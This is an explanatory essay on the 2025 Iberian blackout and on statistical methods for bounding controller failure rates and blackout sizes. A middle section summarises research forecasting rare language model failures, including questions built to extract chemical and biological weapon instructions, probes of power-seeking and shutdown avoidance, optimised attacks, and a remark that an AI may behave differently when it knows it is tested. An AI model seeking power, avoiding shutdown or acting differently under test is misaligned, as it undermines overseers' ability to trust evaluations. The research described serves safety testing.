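At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, which cut off more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The automation involved was ordinary. Relays disconnected the plants, and people switched the shunt reactors, which lower grid voltage, by hand. The Spanish government's inquiry ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

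The voltage had been swinging since mid-morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions before the collapse, mostly of reactors and lines. EPRI is an American research institute, and its review relies on the panel's interim findings. Iberdrola and Endesa, which have power plants in Spain, paid for the review.

Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate across the grid. An oscillation at 0.63 hertz lasted from 12:03 to about 12:08, and the panel traced it to unstable power electronics in southern Spain. Another, at 0.2 hertz, lasted from 12:19 to about 12:22 and followed a known pattern in which large regions of the European grid swing against each other. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) recounts that the operators responded under a protocol agreed between Spain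 and France, reducing exports to France and switching 11 lines in Spain back into service.

These measures damped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded high-voltage line can supply more reactive power than it absorbs. Operators had also disconnected reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down.

At 12:32:00, voltage began to rise at many points. Large wind and solar plants were cutting their output by about 500 megawatts. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on its findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the rest of the sequence.

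| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar generation disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
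| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose further and reached the relay limits at other plants. Every later disconnection had the same effect.

When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, which was within limits. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the relay responsible was measuring the 220-kilovolt side. Such transformers can adjust their ratio to correct the voltage on that side, but EPRI notes that they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, and the voltage was changing faster than that.

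Spain and Portugal also had automatic emergency schemes that disconnect customers and pumps when the frequency falls. These schemes worked as designed, but engineers had built them for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage, and EPRI thinks the disconnections may have made the problem worse. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia, which comes from heavy spinning generators and slows changes in frequency, would not have prevented the blackout either.

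Power returned over the following hours, taking as long as 16 hours in some parts of Spain. Failed voice links were among the problems that slowed restoration.

### Which causes were on a list

EPRI describes several years in which voltage on the Spanish grid rose above its limits and protection equipment disconnected plants and customers. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in the south-west rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes and passed 440 kilovolts in places. Two days later it fell just as fast. Nobody has published a full report on either event, so it is unclear how seriously the operator took them.

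Spanish rules required the fixed power factor. Almost all other grids with a large share of renewables had abandoned the practice ten to twenty years earlier, according to EPRI. These plants could easily have passed an FMEA, because they were doing what the rules required. An STPA of the command "reduce output" would have been more likely to reveal the danger, provided the analyst knew that the command also changed the voltage.

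Anyone could have seen from the regulations that the safety margin was small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service.

The weakness of the conventional plants was only partly known. These plants were supposed to adjust their reactive power to support the voltage, but several large ones met the required value less than 75% of the time. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found such shortfalls had happened before in Spain. But operators could not see in real time how much support was missing, according to pv magazine. Only ten conventional plants were scheduled to provide voltage support that day, the lowest number of the year according to the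 Spanish government, as cited by the German think tank Agora Energiewende. One of the two plants assigned to the south-west had dropped out the night before, and the operator did not schedule a replacement.

The operator certainly knew that people switched its reactors by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and staff had no time to connect the rest. This is close to the last entry in the voltage agent's table, a reactor that is still disconnected when the voltage rises again. But anyone who fills in that table today knows what happened in Spain, so the similarity doesn't prove that an analyst in 2024 would have written the same entry.

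The operators had listed oscillations as a hazard, with a remedy that involved reconnecting lines. Engineers also knew that reconnecting lines raises the voltage. EPRI could not tell from the published information whether anyone had studied how many lines to reconnect, or which ones. If nobody had, the protocol dealt with oscillations without a check on its effect on voltage.

The relay settings were much harder to see. The panel found plants whose relays disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some relays that acted with no delay. Each owner could have looked up its own settings, but the danger came from many plants disconnecting together. Grid operators had almost no view of rooftop solar, because they mostly could not monitor or control units below one megawatt. There had been a warning in February 2025, when a fault in Sri Lanka caused many solar inverters to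 disconnect at once and the whole country lost power, although in that case the voltage had fallen.

The emergency plans did not cover a nationwide cascade of disconnections caused by high voltage. ENTSO-E describes the Iberian blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, and Kurmayer notes in *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes* that a sharp drop in voltage typically caused earlier blackouts. Even so, the panel considered the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. It amended two recommendations from the investigation of that incident to cover fast rises in voltage, and added new ones.

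Europe's incident scale has a related gap. According to *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, the scale registers high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain, voltage exceeded 110% of the reference value for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not count as a voltage violation. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. The scale is meant to classify incidents, not warn of them, but an operator who used its thresholds as alarms would have received no alert about either problem.

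Albustami and Taha conclude that the minute-by-minute path to the blackout would have been hard to predict, but that the mechanism was visible beforehand. That seems right for most of the factors, though a large grid has many known weaknesses, and it is much easier to pick out the important ones after they have combined.

They also offer a way to look for the mechanism without listing every path. Their method estimates how close each possible event would push the voltage at each plant's relay to the disconnection point. They tested 185 events on four standard model grids. Detailed simulation showed that 55 of these would make further plants disconnect, and the method flagged all 55, along with five harmless events. But when it had only measurements from the transmission side, it could not reach a safe verdict for 98% of the plants. Spanish operators also had limited sight of voltages inside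 the plants, so the method might mainly have shown that they had too little data.

The list of causes is still incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel admitting that it could not establish why some generators disconnected before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. Some disconnections may be missing from the sequence of events. The parties also disagree about responsibility, which the panel had no mandate to assign. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain plants had not controlled voltage as the rules required. According to Enlit, it repeated after the final report that it "did not fail".

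### What the panel recommended

PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports 23 recommendations, 13 of them tied directly to root causes. Renewable plants should respond to voltage wherever possible, instead of running at a fixed power factor. Spain should keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kilovolts. Grid operators should check relay settings, monitor oscillations, keep enough fast reactive support available and display the remaining margin in the control room. Small solar units should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, and emergency plans should cover rapid changes in voltage as well as in frequency. The panel also recommends realistic tests every three years of restarting the grid after a blackout. The recommendations are voluntary, but Red Eléctrica says Spain has already carried out many of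 them or is doing so.

The panel also wants operators to investigate unexpected generator disconnections during normal operation. Operators could then list the hazards revealed by small events, such as the one on 22 April, before such events combine into a large one. Countries other than Spain need to do this too. Balkan Green Energy News reports that an ENTSO-E panel confirmed in April 2026 that high voltage also caused North Macedonia's blackout in May 2025. The IET, a British engineering institution, warns in a review for the energy regulator Ofgem that some of the same failings could in time appear in Britain.

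The panel recommends handing control of the shunt reactors to automatic equipment because people were too slow to switch them. This equipment could have connected the idle reactors in time, but if badly designed, it could also disconnect every reactor in a region within seconds because of one wrong measurement. The equipment needs its own hazard analysis before anyone turns it on.

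## Estimating the chance of a failure nobody listed

Automatic equipment for switching Spain's reactors could pass a careful hazard analysis and still do something harmful that no analyst listed. The operator cannot use the analysis to estimate how likely that is, because the analysis has no entry for it. A record of trials can help, since a trial without harm is evidence against every kind of failure, listed or not, provided that someone would notice the failure.

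### Counting clean hours

Suppose a controller completes n trials without a failure, and that each trial has the same independent chance p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has probability p of failing in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were larger than 3/n, a record with no failures would therefore occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

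To show that the voltage agent from the hazard analysis fails less than once in 10,000 hours, its operator needs 30,000 hours without a failure, or about 3.4 years. If the agent fails once during that time, the operator needs about 47,000 hours in total. Control-room staff who stop a bad command have to record it as a failure, because otherwise the record measures the agent and the staff together and is weak evidence of how the agent would perform alone.

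Operators usually install a useful controller at more than one site, so a failure rate that is acceptable for one copy may be too high for all of them together. If each copy fails once in 10,000 hours on average, 500 substations with one copy each will have a failure about every 20 hours. An operator who will accept only one failure in ten years across all 500 would need to see them all run for thirty years without a failure to be confident of meeting that limit.

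### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aviation faced this problem long before grids did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

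Butler and Finelli then checked whether two popular shortcuts would help. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

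The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and all three run every second, the combined system fails about once in 100 million hours, provided the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in any hour could range from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An operator who buys controllers from two suppliers so that they can check each other should expect the same problem, because situations that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the other.

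Testing is more practical for controllers that act infrequently and run quickly in a simulator. A dispatch program that acts every five minutes makes 120,000 decisions in 10,000 hours, so the rule of three requires 360,000 decisions without a failure. Simulating them takes 100 hours at one second each, or about two months at the 15 seconds that Albustami and Taha needed to simulate a grid's response in detail. However, the simulator has to present each situation as often as the real network would, and someone has to decide whether all 360,000 decisions were correct.

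Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a Bayesian route, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who begins in near-complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

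t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 30,000 without one is only one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Strong prior beliefs reduce the observation needed, but they may have to be very strong. In one example, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand. The observer has to believe that the system meets this requirement before the test begins.

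Littlewood and Strigini also explain why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them removes less danger. In one military-style command system, when the estimated average time to failure was 289 units, testers had to run the software for 22 times that long. When the average had grown to 1,054 units, they had to run it for 70 times that long. Data from other large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

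Builders of physical equipment can shorten the wait by testing it under heavier stress than it will meet in service. A cable that carries 1,000 amperes safely will normally carry 800. The same inference is unreliable for software, because a program can handle a large disturbance correctly and fail on a smaller one with an unusual combination of measurements.

A supplier's past success adds little evidence either. If eight earlier products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the standard estimate of the chance that the ninth will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That falls far short of showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

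Industrial standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of systems, while another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Nobody has overcome this statistical limit since 1993, but it applies to extreme reliability targets. If a controller may fail once in a year or two without serious harm, running without failure can provide reasonable evidence of its reliability within a few years.

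### Estimating how often something new will happen

Operators of established networks usually have an incident log, which contains evidence about what is still missing from it. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of incident that appear in the log exactly once. With N₁ as the number of those kinds and N as the number of incidents, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about

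N₁ / N

If a log holds 400 incidents and 12 kinds of incident appear in it exactly once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a kind not in the log is 12/400, or 3%. At 100 incidents a year, the operator should expect roughly three such incidents in the coming year.

The formula can be derived by imagining that one incident is removed from the log at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 399 only if it was the only example, which is true of 12 of the 400 incidents. If future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, the next incident has about the same chance of being of a kind not yet in the log.

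With so few singletons, the estimate is rough. A common approximation for its standard error is √(N₁ + 2N₂)/N, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 8, the standard error is 1.3%, so the true chance could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 5.6%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer sorts the log. If she separates generator disconnections by relay type, voltage and cause instead of filing them all under one category, she will have more singletons and get a higher estimate from the same events. The operator should fix the categories before counting, preferably by grouping events that require the same response from staff.

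Events that were never logged can't count toward the estimate. Europe's incident scale missed the Iberian overvoltage, for example, and some of the plants that disconnected had no fault recordings. Gaps like these can make the estimate too low. Good-Turing also estimates only the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, not how bad it will be. It is still the most direct check on a hazard analysis that an operator can run. If the log shows that a tenth of last year's incidents weren't on the hazard list, a team that believes the list is complete should be able to explain why.

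### Combining tests with prior confidence

The rule of three uses only a controller's test record, even if engineers have also proved parts of the program correct or reviewed every line. Bayesian methods can include such knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible failure rate is. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, and an assessor can make a system look safe by choosing a convenient prior.

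In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then uses the distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst answer. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) provided much of the basis for this method, starting from the observation that nobody can claim with certainty that a system is safe.

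Consider the automatic reactor switch again. A demand is an occasion on which it has to act, such as a fast rise in voltage. Engineers are 90% confident that its program contains no fault, and it has handled 1,000 independent demands correctly. They have no idea how often it would fail if a fault were present, so call that chance x. The expected chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.1x(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰)

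The numerator is the chance that a fault exists, went undetected through all 1,000 demands and causes a failure now. The denominator is the chance of the clean record, whether or not a fault exists.

| Failure chance x if a fault exists | Chance that the fault stays hidden for 1,000 demands | Expected failure chance on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.00104 | 0.35 | 0.000039 |
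| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.000009 |

Tests would almost certainly have revealed a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that causes failures very rarely adds little risk. The worst case lies between the two, near one failure in 1,000 demands, and gives an expected failure chance of about 0.00004. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove how to find the worst case when the assessor divides the possible failure rates into several ranges and gives a probability for each. The resulting prior puts all the probability on a few failure rates. They point out that this prior is a cautious reading of the evidence, which the assessor doesn't have to believe.

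Laplace's rule of succession, which also produced the 90% for the supplier's ninth product, gives (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 2), or about 0.001, for the same record, which is 25 times higher. The whole difference comes from the engineers' 90%, because Laplace's rule treats every failure chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start and so gives no weight to the program being perfect.

Over the next 1,000 demands, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of at least one failure, while the conservative method gives at most 2.6%. The 2.6% figure comes from a different worst-case prior, with x near 0.0007, so an assessor can't work out the most pessimistic prior once and reuse it for every question. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative.

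When the prior doubt is small, the worst-case chance on the next demand is roughly

0.37 × (doubt / confidence) / number of clean demands

Raising the engineers' confidence from 90% to 99% improves the result about as much as running ten times as many tests. Engineers can raise their confidence figure in an afternoon, while the extra tests may take years, so a regulator should ask how they arrived at the figure.

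The engineers can reasonably base their confidence on the record of past assessments. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough and costly safety assessments turned out badly wrong. Strigini (2023) recommends studying the history of such claims to learn how much to doubt new ones of the same kind. If claims made with 90% confidence had proved correct only 70% of the time, the engineers should enter 70%, and the worst-case chance would rise to 0.00014.

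Strigini also explains that as a system's record of safe operation grows, the system becomes less and less likely to be very unreliable, even if it is among the 10% that contain a fault. That justifies expanding a controller's use gradually while monitoring it.

The method suits simple programs much better than complicated ones. An engineer can defend 90% confidence in a proven cap like the battery controller's 50-megawatt limit. The same figure would be hard to justify for a neural network or an AI agent, which almost certainly fails on some inputs. An assessor can instead give 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some small number, but needs evidence for that number, and the final estimate can't be far below it.

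### Extrapolating from the nearest misses

A trial without a failure may still have come close to one, so engineers record how near a voltage came to its limit as well as whether it exceeded that limit. Something similar is possible with language models because their answers to the same input vary. A model given the same input 1,000 times may behave well 999 times and badly once, so each input has a measurable chance of producing the bad behaviour.

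Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They use it to forecast failures that testers have not yet seen. For the voltage agent, an input would be a description of the grid's condition, and the behaviour might be disconnecting a reactor while voltage is high.

The tester first draws inputs at random from those the agent will meet in service and measures the elicitation probability p of each, either by repeated sampling or by calculating it from the model's internal output probabilities. The tester then converts each p to a score,

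ψ = −log(−log p)

which spreads out the very small and very large probabilities. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the score against the logarithm of S, the share of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

After fitting a and b, the tester extends the line to the rarest input expected in service. If the agent will handle n inputs, about one input in n should score as high as the most dangerous one, so the forecast for that score is −(log n + b)/a. The tester then converts the score back to an elicitation probability.

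The forecast can rise steeply. Suppose the slope a is −2 and that one input in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%.

| Share of inputs at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 inputs once would probably see no failure. After 100,000 inputs in service, the agent would probably have received one on which it fails half the time.

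Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models that newer ones have since replaced. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 questions that tried to obtain instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast the probability that the most dangerous question among 10,000 to 90,000 others would obtain instructions. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to make a forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

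The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. In absolute terms, the average errors were below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model different standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. A network operator would need to know what a model does in open-ended work, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may not match its answers to such questions.

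In a follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a more serious weakness. They applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. It was too low by a factor of about 60 for one model, which they chose as an example because the error was large.

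They trace the errors to three sources. A line fitted to ten points is noisy, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may curve, which can make the forecast too high or too low. If the inputs in service include a rare, dangerous kind that the test missed, the line fits only the ordinary inputs and the forecast is too low. They built an example in which 0.32% of inputs were attacks optimised against the model. A test set of 44 inputs usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

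That last error matters most for unlisted failures. Extrapolation works when the unseen danger is a more extreme version of one the tester has measured, but a grid condition unlike anything in the test set may not follow the same trend.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest retraining the model until its failures follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. A version that barely changed the model cut the error on the toxic messages by a factor of about 3. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer. An operator would therefore need a test that played no part in the training.

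Other researchers search for rare failures directly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues run a batch of inputs, keep the worst fraction, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth three times and 30% of the final batch fails, they estimate the probability of failure as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0003. They used this method to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

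This method avoids a long extrapolation, but the tester must cause many failures deliberately, so a network operator could use it only in a simulator. Eshra and colleagues also drew their inputs from an artificial distribution and found that the probabilities changed substantially when they chose another. They say their figures are meant for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

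*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two approaches by first estimating the danger of each query efficiently, then using extreme value theory to forecast the worst query in a set held back from the test. None of these studies involved a power grid or a communications network, so it is an open question whether an agent's dangerous commands follow a predictable trend.

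### When the estimates stop applying

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the trials. On a network, that assumption can fail even if nobody changes the controller. New solar plants change how voltage responds to a command, and a new data centre changes the pattern of demand. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

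Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different extremes. So an operator who checks that this year's average voltages and flows match last year's learns little about the worst hour.

Updates cause a related problem, because a controller that receives new software every month never runs one version for more than about 730 hours. Alone, that record can show only that the current version fails less than once in 243 hours, or about ten days. Engineers usually argue that most of the program is unchanged, so the older record still counts. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, study claims of this type, such as "proven in use" and "at least equivalent". The argument is reasonable when someone can show that the update is no worse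 than the previous version. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and as Littlewood and Strigini observe, there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. If a supplier replaces the language model underlying an AI agent, most of the agent's record no longer applies, even if its name and instructions stay the same.

Trials are also less independent than they look. Suppose an operator runs ten copies of a controller in one region for 3,000 hours each and counts 30,000 hours without a failure. All ten run the same program and meet the same storms and heatwaves. If region-wide conditions trigger the failure, the operator has 3,000 hours of evidence and can rule out only a rate above one failure in 1,000 hours. Because 3,000 hours is about four months, the trial may also have missed winter. Simulated trials can be just as repetitive if 30,000 of them are slight variations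 on 300 basic cases.

Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly change the result of conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors can use more general models that allow for correlated failures, but they then have to estimate or bound the correlation.

An average over all hours can also hide a dangerous condition that rarely occurs. Suppose a controller can fail only on sunny spring holiday afternoons when demand is exceptionally low, and there is one such afternoon each year. The 30,000 clean hours include about three of them. A controller with a 63% chance of failing on each would still get through all three 5% of the time, so the record cannot rule out a failure chance that high. On the day of the Iberian blackout, unusually few conventional plants were supporting the voltage, so thousands of clean hours from more ordinary days would have been poor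 evidence about the risk that day.

Finally, an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, in which case the trials do not measure its behaviour in service.

### What an honest estimate can claim

An estimate is useful only with its conditions attached. For the voltage agent, the designer might honestly write:

Version 4 recommended voltage settings for 30,000 hours on this network without a harmful recommendation. If the hours were independent and conditions stay the same, a failure rate above one in 10,000 hours would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The trial included only three afternoons of exceptionally low demand, too few to support a claim about such conditions. In the operator's log, about 3% of incidents were the only one of their kind. The estimate no longer applies once the software or the network changes materially.

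The designer should also define "harmful" in the statement and identify who checked the recommendations. If the designer adds a conservative Bayesian figure, the statement should include the prior confidence and the reasons for it. For a forecast from near misses, it should include the source of the test inputs and how far the designer extrapolated.

With a few years of data, an operator can reject a controller that fails every month, compare two controllers if both have faced the same conditions, and estimate how many new kinds of incident to plan for. Feasible testing cannot show that a complicated controller fails less than once in a million hours on a network that keeps changing. An operator who needs that level of safety has to rely on something other than the controller's record, such as a simple limit on its commands that engineers can prove correct.

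## Estimating how large a failure could become

An operator who knows that a controller fails about once in 10,000 hours still doesn't know whether the next failure will black out a street or a country. The average size of past blackouts is a poor guide, because a few very large events produce much of that average.

### Why the average misleads

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) covers the blackouts that North American power companies reported between 1984 and 2006. On the Western grid, 111 of them cut off at least 100 megawatts. The average was about 1,500 megawatts, but roughly three quarters were below 1,000. The largest cut off 30,390 megawatts, nearly a fifth of the 22-year total.

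They then drew 200,000 artificial blackouts from the same distribution to see how long an operator would have to wait for a reliable average. An average from one year of blackouts fell within 500 megawatts of the true average only 15% of the time, and an average from ten years did so 53% of the time. Even after 50 years, during which any grid would change, the standard error would be about 280 megawatts.

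Blackout sizes have a heavy tail, so very large blackouts are rare but common enough to dominate total losses. Carreras and colleagues advise operators to report how often blackouts of a given size occur instead of quoting averages. On the Western grid, a blackout of more than 10,000 megawatts occurs about every 11 years, but the gaps vary widely, and more than half should be shorter than eight years.

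### What blackout records show

Most researchers describe the tail with a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. Above some minimum size m, the share of blackouts larger than x is

(m / x)^α

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. Doubling the size halves the share of blackouts that exceed it if α is 1, and cuts that share to a quarter if α is 2.

*Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) used the same reports but rescaled each blackout to electricity demand in 2000, because 300 megawatts was a larger share of demand in 1984. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gathered results from other countries. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) analysed events at five local American utilities, measuring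 each by its cost to customers.

| Record | Measure of size | Exponent α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western grid | Power lost | 0.98 | Carreras and colleagues |
| Eastern grid | Power lost | 0.82 | Carreras and colleagues |
| North America | Power lost | 1.16 | Carreras and colleagues |
| North America | Power lost | 1.2 | Hines and colleagues |
| North America | Customers cut off | 0.82 | Carreras and colleagues |
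| North America | Customers cut off | 1.14 | Hines and colleagues |
| Europe | Energy not supplied | 0.7 | Hartmann and colleagues |
| Five US utilities | Cost to customers | 0.73 to 1.47 | Ahmad and Dobson |

The exponent depends on what researchers measure. For one utility, *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports 1.3 for the number of outages in an event but 0.83 for the customer minutes lost. The exponent also depends on where researchers start the tail. For customers cut off, Carreras and colleagues start at 90,000 and Hines and colleagues at 291,000. Whether the exponent is above 1 matters because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite mean, so the average tends to keep growing as more events are recorded.

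Researchers also disagree about whether the tail is a true power law. Hines and colleagues compared it with a Weibull distribution, whose tail falls much faster, and the Weibull failed to predict the largest blackouts. A lognormal distribution is harder to rule out because it can look much like a power law over a limited range. *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024) examines deliberate power cuts by Californian utilities to prevent wildfires. The lognormal fitted these shutoffs slightly better, but not by enough to reject the power law. The power law fitted the Eastern grid's power losses poorly, which Carreras and colleagues attribute to a shortage of large blackouts in the data.

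For an operator, the shape of the curve matters less than this dispute suggests. Ahmad and Dobson fitted both a power law and a lognormal to each utility's event costs, capping the cost of an event at that of a month-long total blackout. For four of the five utilities, the standard error of the average cost of a large event was at least 65% of the average under either curve. Only the fifth, a mostly urban utility, had a usable average, and only under the lognormal. They propose averaging the logarithms of the costs instead, which gives the typical order of magnitude of a large event's cost with a standard error below 10% for every utility. They pair this measure with the frequency of large events.

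### An example with an exponent of 1.2

Hines and colleagues found a power-law exponent of 1.2 for blackouts above roughly 1,000 megawatts. With that exponent, 6.3% of these blackouts (10^−1.2) would exceed 10,000 megawatts, ten times the minimum size.

Their share of the expected loss is much larger. If loss is proportional to the megawatts cut off, weighting each size by how often it occurs gives the share of loss from blackouts larger than x:

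(m / x)^(α − 1)

Blackouts at least ten times the minimum size make up 6.3% of events but account for 10^−0.2, or 63%, of the expected loss. Half of all blackouts in this distribution are below about 1,800 megawatts, but the mean is 6,000 megawatts, and only 12% exceed it.

A failure on a real grid cannot cut off more than the grid's total demand. Carreras and colleagues put the whole Western grid at about 150,000 megawatts, 150 times the minimum in the example. The table shows how the answer changes with the exponent, with and without a cap at that size.

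| Exponent α | Events over ten times the minimum, no cap | Their share of loss, no cap | Their share of loss, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% | Infinite mean | 66% |
| 1.0 | 10% | Infinite mean | 54% |
| 1.2 | 6.3% | 63% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 32% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 10% | 9% |

With an exponent of 1.2, the cap lowers the mean from 6,000 megawatts to 3,800, because over a third of the uncapped mean came from events too large to be physically possible on the grid. With an exponent of 2, the cap hardly changes the mean.

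Extrapolation towards the cap is very sensitive to the exponent. Hines and colleagues estimated that a North American blackout with a 1% chance of occurring in any year would be 186,000 megawatts. IEEE Spectrum's *Blackout Threat Unmitigated a Decade After the Northeast Went Dark* notes that this is three times the size of the 2003 blackout in the north-east, the worst in American history. The fitted exponent is 1.2, plus or minus 0.1. The same calculation gives about 125,000 megawatts at 1.3 and about 300,000 at 1.1.

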